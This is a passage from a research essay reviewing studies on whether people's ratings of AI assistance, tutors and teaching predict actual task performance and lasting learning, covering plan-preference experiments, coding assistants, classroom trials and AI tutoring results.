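A defender of ratings can object that the feeling of understanding is usually right, and Nguyen accepts much of this. People often find a subject easy because they have a lot of experience with it, which tends to bring skill. Nguyen cites Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that ease is a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones.

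A similar calculation works for understanding. Let p be the share of explanations that people really understand, h the chance that an explanation feels clear when they have understood it, and f the chance that it feels clear when they haven't. Among the explanations that feel clear, the share they understand is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose people understand 60% of the explanations they read, and that 90% of the ones they understand feel clear, as do 30% of the ones they don't. They then understand about 82% of the explanations that feel clear, so the feeling is quite informative. Now suppose better writing makes 90% of the explanations they don't understand feel clear too. The share of all explanations that feel clear rises from 66% to 90%, but people understand only 60% of those, the same as for explanations overall, so the feeling no longer indicates understanding. If people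 rate explanations by how clear they feel, ratings go up a lot and understanding doesn't change.

Quick, obvious failures help keep the feeling of understanding reliable, because they teach people how far to trust it. Nguyen gives the example of engineers, who can tell that their theory of bridge-building is wrong if their bridges keep falling down. People get much less correction on moral questions, or on scientific claims they can't check themselves, and someone revising fractions may get none until the exam.

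Bjork (1999) observed that objective signs of competence, such as the problems people can solve, are generally reliable in everyday life but can mislead during training, when rapid improvement may come with poor retention. A person who solves another fraction problem just after reading a worked solution has better evidence of understanding than someone who only found the solution clear, but both may overestimate what they will be able to do next week.

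The feeling of understanding is least reliable for beginners who read fluent explanations without attempting anything themselves. Trying a new problem a few days later without the assistant would give them much better evidence of whether they understand.

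## Whether people can tell which help benefits them

Several research teams have asked people to judge some form of help and then measured its effect on them. Some teams timed people while they still had the help, some tested people minutes after it ended, and one pair of researchers followed students into their next courses. Tests of assisted performance are a good place to start, because people should find it easier to predict which help will get a task done than to predict what they will remember.

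### Two plans for the same question

Balepur and colleagues ran the most direct test, using step-by-step plans. They had language models write two plans for each of 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions. The plans listed what to work out but never gave an answer. For a question about where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

Most of the 126 users saw both plans before attempting a question, and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The software then gave them one at random, regardless of which they had picked. They had 180 seconds to answer, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

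The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs. Tossing a coin would get 50%. Balepur and colleagues also tried several substitutes for users' opinions, and none of them reached 63%:

| What predicted the more helpful plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's prediction of what would help users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
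| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| How well an AI agent did when it followed the plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

A majority vote could hide good individual judgement, since a plan that suits one person may not suit another. The study tested this by randomly giving users either the plan they had picked or the one they had rejected. Their accuracy and speed were about the same either way. The random assignment makes this the study's most convincing result.

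### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try the same question with both plans, because they would know the answer after the first attempt. So a plan might look helpful only because stronger problem-solvers happened to receive it. Balepur and colleagues accounted for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items at the same time.

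In their version, each user has a skill θ, and each combination of a question and a plan has a difficulty β. The chance that the user answers correctly is

P(correct) = σ(γ × (θ − β)),

where σ is the same function that turns reward gaps into preferences, and γ is how sharply the item separates stronger users from weaker ones. The model also uses the time people took on correct answers, and expects them to take longer when the difficulty is high compared with their skill.

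Suppose γ is 1, and plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and goes to users with a skill of 1.5, who succeed 73% of the time. Plan B has a difficulty of −0.5 and goes to users with a skill of −0.5, who succeed 50% of the time. Plan A has the higher raw score. But a user with a skill of 0.5 would succeed 50% of the time with plan A and 73% of the time with plan B, so plan B is more helpful. β also includes the question's difficulty, but both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference between their difficulties comes from the plans.

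The main finding doesn't depend on this method, because simple averages of accuracy and speed gave similar results. But the combined score hides a difference between the two. In maths, users preferred the faster plan in 61.3% of pairs and the more accurate plan in only 49.7%. They may have had some sense of which plan would be quicker, but not of which would lead them to the right answer. In trivia the figures were much closer, at 56.3% for speed and 53.0% for accuracy.

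These percentages probably understate how well people judge. Each plan received only eight or nine attempts on average, so the plan that did better in the study must sometimes have been the less helpful one. If the plan that did better was truly more helpful in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge would score only 80%, and a score of 55.7% would mean that users were right about 60% of the time. With 150 pairs, someone guessing at random would usually score between 42% and 58%. The study therefore shows that users' preferences were a poor guide to which plan would help, but not that they were completely uninformative.

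### What made a plan look helpful

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether simple features of a plan predicted users' preferences. Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. They also preferred plans that repeated words from the question in trivia, and plans with repetitive wording in maths, perhaps because these looked orderly. Together, the features explained about 12% of the variation in preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and about 5% in trivia, where shorter plans helped a little.

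People preferred short plans, even though Lambert says that length can raise an answer's rating. People who are about to carry out a plan may want less text than people who are only grading it.

The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, the question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. The first plan was to look for his "major films", and the second was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but it led five of them to a page about *John Carter*, a flop. With the second plan, 67% of users answered correctly, compared with 100% with the first.

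In one maths problem, users had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player averages per game. She scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each game. Most users preferred a plan that works with the season's totals and divides by the number of games at the end. The other plan divides first, which gives 23 points a game, then subtracts 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point shots. That leaves 9 points, or three shots. Both plans are correct, but only 30% of users got the right answer with the preferred plan, while everyone got it with the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the more familiar approach.

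A more careful reader might not have done much better. When the researchers examined 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, most of the failures came from people or the AI agent carrying out correct steps badly, so someone who checked those plans for mistakes would often have found none.

People's preferences poorly predicted even how well they performed with a plan's help, and the study didn't test whether they can tell which plans teach them something. Users also gave their preferences before they tried either plan. InstructGPT's contractors similarly ranked responses that they would never have to use.

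### Programmers who rated the assistant after using it

People might judge help better once they have used it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others had an AI model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window, and they rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10 at the end. Those without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

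| Model | Change in time per task | Typed suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b appears to have saved programmers about a minute per task, yet they rated it lower, and accepted fewer of its suggestions, than a model that saved them no time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the mismatch between preferences and performance depends on how programmers responded to CodeLlama-34b. The difference in acceptance rates (5% versus 9%) could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the minute saved (p = 0.12).

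Programmers also had reasonable complaints about CodeLlama-34b. Its suggestions often ignored the code they had already written, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds, roughly twice as long as those of the other two models. People may reasonably dislike an irritating tool even if it saves them a little time, and their ratings can reflect that irritation, which task completion times don't measure.

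Programmers rated chat as significantly more helpful than typed suggestions, but for a given model they performed about equally well with either. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people finished, so a high rating didn't show that someone had finished more tasks.

Two other measures tracked time savings better than ratings did. One was whether programmers kept the code they had accepted. Accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was more likely than code from CodeLlama-7b to remain up to a minute later, which matches the time savings. The other was each model's score on a standard coding test completed without human help, which measures output quality. Programmers were generally faster with higher-scoring models, but with diminishing returns. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only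 about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

So output quality seems to be the better proxy for assisted performance here, at least for telling weak models from decent ones. Mozannar and colleagues didn't test whether the programmers could code better without the AI.

### Rating a memory aid and learning from it

*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller study that measured something closer to learning. In it, 45 students learned difficult English words with a flashcard app that offered AI-written mnemonics. For example, a mnemonic might link "benevolent" to "benefit" and add that a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

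The researchers had two mnemonics for each word. A student who got a word wrong saw one of them and rated it from 1 to 5. A student who got a word right saw both and picked the one they thought would help them learn best. The app also counted how many turns students needed to type the definition correctly. By that measure, the better mnemonic was the one whose readers needed fewer turns.

Students' ratings and choices agreed with each other on 67.5% of 80 pairs. Ratings agreed with learning on 50.7% of 73 pairs, and choices agreed with learning on 40.7% of 59 pairs. The correlation between each student's rating and the number of turns that student needed was −0.06. If ratings tracked learning, the correlation should have been strongly negative, because students should need fewer turns with a better mnemonic.

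Random guessing would often produce a result as low as 40.7% (24 of 59 pairs), so the figure is weak evidence that students tended to pick the worse mnemonic. The students who chose between mnemonics had also just answered correctly, so they may not have been the ones who needed help with that word. The correlation avoids this problem, but the number of turns also depends on the word's difficulty and the student's memory, which could hide a modest link.

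The study also measured only short-term learning. A student finished with a word once they typed its definition correctly, and the comparison didn't include a test a week later. Because of the disagreement, the researchers trained their mnemonic writer on ratings, choices and learning together. The samples were small, so the study is better treated as an early result that agrees with the plan study than as strong evidence on its own.

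### Physics classes that felt worse and taught more

The best evidence that people misjudge their own learning comes from classrooms without any AI. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019) ran an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For two class meetings, they randomly split the students between two rooms. In one room, an experienced instructor lectured and solved example problems while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the other, the students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The students swapped methods for the second meeting.

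The handouts, slides and solutions were identical, and the instructors hadn't seen the test questions. The main difference was whether students attempted each problem before seeing how to solve it. This is close to the difference between a worked solution and a hint, except that everyone in the physics experiment eventually saw the full solution.

At the end of each class, students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. After the active class, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than after the lecture but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student in the active class scored higher than about 68% of the students in the lecture but rated their learning lower than about 71% of them did.

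Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to effort, which students took as a sign that they weren't learning. That fits Soderstrom and Bjork's account of why easy practice feels productive.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about assistants. The test came immediately after the class, so it measured unaided performance but not retention. The students had also spent eleven weeks in a course taught mainly through interactive lectures, so they may have disliked the change as well as the effort. Deslauriers and colleagues think students can discover the value of active classes over a semester. If so, people might also come to appreciate an assistant that gives hints, although first-day ratings would put it at a disadvantage.

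Students outside Harvard have reacted similarly. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77% of students in lecture-based classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of group activity.

### Student ratings of teachers

Universities commonly use student evaluations to measure how well professors teach, which raises the same question as AI ratings do about whether people can recognise what benefits them. The Harvard Gazette's story about the physics experiment, *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (2019), includes the remark that evaluations "seem to be completely uncorrelated with actual learning".

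Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take a fixed sequence of courses. They could therefore compare professors fairly and see how each professor's students did in later courses with other professors. The data covered more than 10,000 students, according to *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, Orzel's blog post about the research.

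Carrell and West found that professors with better evaluations tended to have students who scored higher in the current course, but the evaluations poorly predicted how those students did in later courses. Students seem to have recognised teaching that helped them with the next exam, but not teaching that prepared them for later courses.

Exam results had a similar problem. In mathematics, students whose professors got good results in the first course did worse in related courses later on. Students of more experienced and senior professors in mathematics and science scored lower in those professors' courses but better afterwards. Orzel describes this negative relationship as small, but it is still a problem for replacing ratings with a quick test, because a professor can raise scores at the end of a course without improving what students can do a year later.

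This study's measure of benefit is the closest here to lasting learning, because a later course requires students to remember what they learned and apply it to new material. Its setting is also the furthest from AI assistants. A student who evaluates a professor is judging a whole term of teaching, with exams along the way, while someone who rates an assistant's answer is usually reacting to a few paragraphs.

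### Satisfaction and the grade

Ratings can also reflect things that have little to do with the quality of the help. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025), students on a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana gave 1,527 ratings of the feedback on their written answers. Six AI models and the human teaching assistants each graded some of the answers, and students didn't know who had graded which.

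Students who received higher grades were more likely to be satisfied with the feedback. Poličar and colleagues don't report how large this effect was, but they included the grades for the answer and the whole assignment in their statistical model so that generous grading wouldn't distort the comparison. A developer who compared graders only by their average ratings would risk favouring a lenient one. Part of the effect may exist because students who understand the material also get more out of the comments. But students were likely to be less satisfied when they got something wrong, which is when they have the most to learn from feedback.

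Students also didn't seem to notice when a grader was unreliable. The smallest model, Llama-8B, correctly judged whether an answer met a marking criterion about 75% of the time, compared with 85% to 90% for the other models. On hard questions, it gave too many marks to about 45% of the answers. Yet students didn't rate its feedback significantly lower than the teaching assistants' feedback. Each grader received fewer than 200 ratings on average, so the study could have missed a small difference.

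The only preference students showed was a slight one for AI feedback on answers they had got right. Poličar and colleagues think this may be because the teaching assistants often wrote little more than "ok", while the AI models explained why the answer was correct. Students may have learned something from these explanations or simply enjoyed reading them, and the study didn't test which.

### When people's judgements were right

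In some studies, people did feel they learned more from the method that taught them more. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design of the physics experiment with 146 second-year medical students in Texas. The students learned about high blood pressure and how to read electrocardiograms. In the active sessions, they discussed clinical cases in small teams before the instructor explained the answers. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test after these sessions than after a lecture, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher.

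The two experiments used nearly the same survey questions, so the wording can't explain why the results differ. The medical students had already worked in teams during their first year, so the format was less of a surprise. They also spent only a minute or two on each multiple-choice question before hearing the answer, so they had less time to feel lost. They could probably see why a future doctor would need to practise on cases, too. If effort lowers ratings mainly when it is unfamiliar or seems pointless, an assistant that gives short, well-explained hints might not be unpopular. These explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them.

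A small study suggests that asking people what they can now do may be more informative than asking whether they liked the help. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop with 39 students. In the active version, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data, while in the other they heard about the experiment and analysed a ready-made dataset. The active version was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but not with higher satisfaction or better evaluations.

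People also judged help more accurately when they could see its benefit directly. Programmers tended to keep the code that worked for them, and students rated professors higher when those professors helped them get through the current course. None of these studies found a rating that predicted well how people would do months later without the help.

Even the medical students' judgements were right only on average. Almost all of the improvement in test scores came from students with below-average first-year grades. The stronger half scored 0.05 standard deviations higher after the active sessions, which is indistinguishable from no gain, but their feeling of learning rose by 0.48. A teacher with only the survey would have concluded that the new format helped everyone.

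## What AI help does to performance once it is removed

Instead of asking people how much they learned, researchers can take the help away and test them. Most trials of AI assistants that do this share a design. The researchers randomly split people into groups, and one group practises with the assistant while another practises the same material without it. Then everyone takes the same test alone. Because chance decided who got the assistant, the groups should start out about equally able, and the effect on unaided performance is

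effect = average unaided score after practice with AI − average unaided score after practice without it.

The effect of practising with AI can be negative even when both groups improve. Suppose both groups would have scored 60 before practising, and afterwards the group that practised alone scores 75 and the group that practised with AI scores 68. The effect is −7 points, although the AI group improved by 8.

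### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues used this design in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on 12 fraction problems. The assistant had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

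That gap is probably larger than the assistant's actual effect. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost, and it might have scored lower even if the assistant had no effect.

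The second experiment fixed this by screening people on three easy problems that everyone did alone before practising. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, about 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, which disappeared before the test so that both groups had something taken away. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group (p = 0.019). The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that was no longer significant. The third experiment used reading questions from SAT practice material. After five questions with GPT-5, participants got 76% of the next three right on their own, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped 8% compared with 1%.

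The AI group's lower scores could come from less skill or less willingness to try. Participants earned the same whatever they answered, even if they skipped problems. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71% in the first experiment and the control group about 83%. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%. Skipping therefore explains only part of the gap, though people can also attempt a problem without trying hard.

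Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone starts to feel like more effort. If so, the effect might build up with daily use or wear off after a short break. The experiments lasted only about 15 minutes, so they can't show which happens.

### Students and programmers learning something new

Most adults in those experiments had presumably studied fractions at school. Other researchers have tested people on material they were still learning, which is closer to the situation of someone preparing for an exam.

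*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's maths, according to PsyPost. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, a plain chat interface like ChatGPT's. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included teachers' input and gave students hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without help.

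| | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", but those students didn't think they had learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they hadn't. A developer who looked at practice scores or at the students' opinions would have counted both chatbots as successes.

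GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but exam scores were about the same as for students who practiced with textbooks. The safeguards therefore seem to have prevented harm without producing a benefit on the exam. The trial doesn't show that hints alone made the difference, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

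The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they kept running into errors and had to fix them. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some people in the AI group spent more than 30% of the available time writing messages to the assistant, which helps explain why it saved so little time.

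The debugging result is worrying for anyone who expects people to check an assistant's work, since that requires seeing when code is wrong and why. But the quiz had no questions on writing code, so the AI group might have learned something it didn't measure. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as they could, and people who had set out to learn Trio might have used the assistant differently.

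### Good scores with help and weaker scores alone

Assisted performance would be a convenient proxy if it predicted unaided performance. Two studies from 2026 checked this directly.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone before and after a 20-minute middle phase. In that phase, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI, which never made mistakes, reveal the position of one object. Points were worth money, so people had a reason to try and to limit how much help they asked for.

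Wu and colleagues measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute, and used each person's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute (about 6% of actual speed) for people who had used the AI, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. An evaluator who saw only the middle phase would have slightly overrated the AI users.

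Those figures compare people who chose to ask for help with people who didn't, and 33 of the 82 people who could have asked never did. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, but the results are weaker. Between the first and last phases, people without AI sped up by 1.95 objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who'd had cheap help were slower, taking about 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for those without AI.

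*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using Othello, a board game in which players compete to cover an 8×8 board with their own discs. One group of 111 people played one endgame with an assistant based on GPT-5.5 and then two similar endgames alone, while 100 others played all three alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, and it would share it if asked.

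People playing with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those playing alone. In the later games, the two groups differed by only 0.25 discs (p = 0.55), so having had the assistant had no detectable average effect on performance in those games.

Within the AI group, however, people who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307). Li and colleagues grouped 97 of these players by whether they succeeded in the assisted game and whether they succeeded in the later games alone. Of the 29 who succeeded with the assistant, 11 (38%) also succeeded alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who failed with it. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, but a developer who kept the sessions with the best results as examples of good help would tend to keep those of players who later did worse alone.

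The players' own judgements had a similar problem. After the games they played alone, people who'd had the assistant rated their success at 2.95 out of 7 and the others at 2.51, although the two groups had done equally well. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because within each group people who felt more successful tended to have more discs.

Li and colleagues picked out two players as extreme cases. One first asked the assistant "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This player narrowly won with 33 discs, rated their own success at 6 out of 7 and strongly agreed that the assistant had matched what they wanted. Playing alone, they averaged 24 discs and rated their success at 1. The other player asked about general principles, such as whether to prefer squares on the edge, and lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs. They then averaged 36 discs alone, which tied for the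 best result in the study. This player called the assistant "not helpful" because it kept telling them to think about their opponent's options when they wanted the best move.

The player who kept typing "now?" noticed the drop in performance only after the assistant was removed, and a developer would normally have collected the helpfulness rating by then.

### Ten years of maths homework

All these trials were short, and the researchers decided who got an assistant. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what students did by choice, using records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. It compares word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because they have to read a plot and move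 things around on the screen.

If students were using chatbots, they should have sped up on word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Over the next eleven quarters, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% for college students, 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, and didn't detectably change for ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a related placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when nobody was supervising them.

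To find out whether students were learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues used questions that the placement test assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly, that would be a drop to about 64%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance from 70% to about 81%.

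The fall is less certain than the change in study time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, on average fewer than five answers per question per quarter, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers couldn't see whether any student used AI, and the students in the study-time data weren't the same ones who took the placement test. Four of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

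Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use during study is the only explanation that fits both the fall in performance under supervision and the rise without it. That may be too strong, since the two could have separate causes. Chatbot use during unsupervised tests would be enough to explain the rise, and the fall could come from anything that made word problems harder for recent students, such as weaker reading after the pandemic. AI use during study is still a good explanation because it also accounts for the drop in study time and the lack of any drop among the youngest children. But these records are weaker evidence for it than an experiment would be.

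### AI tutors that raised learning

In other trials, people learned more with AI. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) report the best known, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, which took place in an introductory physics course at Harvard. It involved 194 students, according to Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*. One group had a lesson with an AI tutor at home while the other had the same lesson in class, and a week later they swapped. The students took a test before and after each lesson.

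Students scored an average of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Relative to their starting scores, they learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the published version of the paper, adds that they did so in less time.

The class was a demanding comparison because it used the active method that had outperformed lectures in the earlier Harvard experiment. The tutor was also very different from a plain chatbot. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and instructed it to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. Students may also have gained from working at their own pace, which a class doesn't allow. Kestin and colleagues argue that unguided ChatGPT lets students finish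 assignments without thinking critically, and they don't see their result as a defence of ordinary chatbots.

The students also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, so they, like the medical students in Texas, learned more from the option they preferred.

Less elaborate help can work as well. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, while those without help improved by 1.85%, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. The gain from tutors' help fell between the two, and its difference from ChatGPT's could have been due to chance.

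*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* describes a randomised trial in surgical training, in which an AI system measured how medical students performed a simulated operation and gave them feedback. The feedback improved their performance during practice and in a more realistic simulation of removing a tumour. Of the 23 students who used the system, 22 said they would prefer to learn from both AI and an expert. A later review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled trials of this kind. It found no difference between AI and expert teaching on one measure of skill and a small advantage for AI on another, but a single study with critical flaws contributed nearly 80% of the weight behind that advantage.

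Broader reviews are harder to use because their averages reflect learning only to the extent that students took their tests without AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, for example, pooled university studies and found that the effect did not differ significantly by subject, type of task or length of teaching.

### Answers, hints and effort

The results may conflict because people learn less when an assistant gives them answers than when it gives them hints. Much of the evidence for this compares people who chose to use an assistant in different ways. In the Trio study, according to InfoQ (2026), programmers who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had the AI write the code scored below 40%. The 11-point gap in the second fractions experiment, between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers,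 comes from the same kind of comparison.

Such comparisons are risky because people who choose to use the assistant differently may already differ in other ways. In that experiment, the 12% of the AI group who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group. The assistant can hardly have caused this difference, since they had practised in almost the same way as the control group. They were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly. Similar differences might account for much of the 11-point advantage among participants who chose hints over answers.

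Li and colleagues' study of Othello players also couldn't clearly separate the effect of how people used an assistant from their skill at the start. People who explained their thinking to the assistant more often did better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for the next move more often did worse (−0.22). Those who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages finished their unaided games with 1.78 more discs than people who had never had an assistant. The researchers found no sign that these players had been better at the start, but their measures of early skill barely predicted results even among people who played without AI, so the check wasn't very good.

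Wu and colleagues tried to separate asking for help from not thinking. For each puzzle, they measured the share of time that a person worked before first asking the AI for anything, which they called the solo share. They then estimated how much each person's underlying skill had changed, using a model in which

expected change in skill = 0.668 − 0.531 × initial skill + 0.125 × solo share.

A participant with average initial skill and an average solo share, which measures how long someone worked alone before asking for help, improved by 0.668. People who started out weaker improved more, and so did people with a higher solo share. An extra minute of solo work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of times a person asked for help, they found almost no connection with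 improvement. This suggests that asking often does little harm if people think first. The evidence is weak, though, because the plausible range for the solo-share estimate runs from almost zero (0.002) to 0.246.

To get firmer evidence, researchers have to assign the kind of help people get rather than letting them choose. Bastani and colleagues did this with their two chatbots, and the one that gave hints avoided the harm. Wu and colleagues also cite chess experiments by Poulidis and others (2025), in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention.

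People in the maths trial learned from help that ChatGPT wrote, even though it included worked solutions, so answers aren't always bad for learning. Soderstrom and Bjork's point about difficulties that learners can't overcome may apply here, because a beginner who is completely stuck learns little from struggling. The common feature of the successful trials seems to be that people still had to do the task. Kestin's tutor encouraged students to attempt each problem, and the surgical system could comment on an operation but couldn't perform it for them. With GPT Base, or a chat window that writes complete code, people could skip the part they would have learned from.

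### What the help is compared with, and when the test comes

The effect of an assistant also depends on what people would have done otherwise. The table sets this out for the main trials.

| Trial | What the AI could give | What the others had | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Full answers | The same problems, with solutions shown after mistakes | 6 points lower |
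| Shen and Tamkin | Complete code | The same tasks without AI | 17 points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Full answers | Textbooks and notes | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Textbooks and notes | About the same |
| Li and colleagues, Othello | The best move, if asked | The same games without AI | About the same |
| Kestin and colleagues | Encouragement to try, then the answer | An active class | Higher |
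| *ChatGPT-generated help* | Written help with maths problems | No help | Higher |

The control group in the fractions experiment had a fairly good way to learn because they got corrections as they practised. In the trial of ChatGPT-written help, people without help hardly improved, so almost any useful explanation would have done better. The same assistant, giving full answers, might therefore look harmful in the first experiment and helpful in the second. The first comparison is more relevant to someone with a good teacher, while the second may be more relevant to someone studying with nobody to ask.

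Kestin and colleagues' result is more impressive because their tutor beat a class already known to teach well. They also put more work into their tutor than the researchers in the other trials did, so their result shows what a carefully built tutor can do, not what students get from a general assistant.

The studies on both sides tested people too soon to show whether they retained what they had learned. Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the assistant, Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz as soon as the coding tasks were over, and Kestin and colleagues tested students after each lesson. As with guided practice in the joystick experiment, an early test could hide harm from an assistant that does the work, or make a tutor's benefit look more lasting than it is. It could also exaggerate harm, if people do badly mainly because they are annoyed at losing the assistant or haven't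 got back into the habit of working alone.

Liu and colleagues mention one longer-term study, in which Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who did coursework with AI had a lasting disadvantage. The ALEKS records also cover a much longer period than any of the trials, but they don't show what caused the change.

### Learning that never happened and ability that was lost

Someone who does badly without an assistant may never have learned the skill, or may have learned it and lost it. Both lead to the same test score, but someone who never learned fractions needs teaching, while someone who has become rusty may only need some practice. Researchers call losing a skill "deskilling", and Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call never acquiring it "never-skilling".

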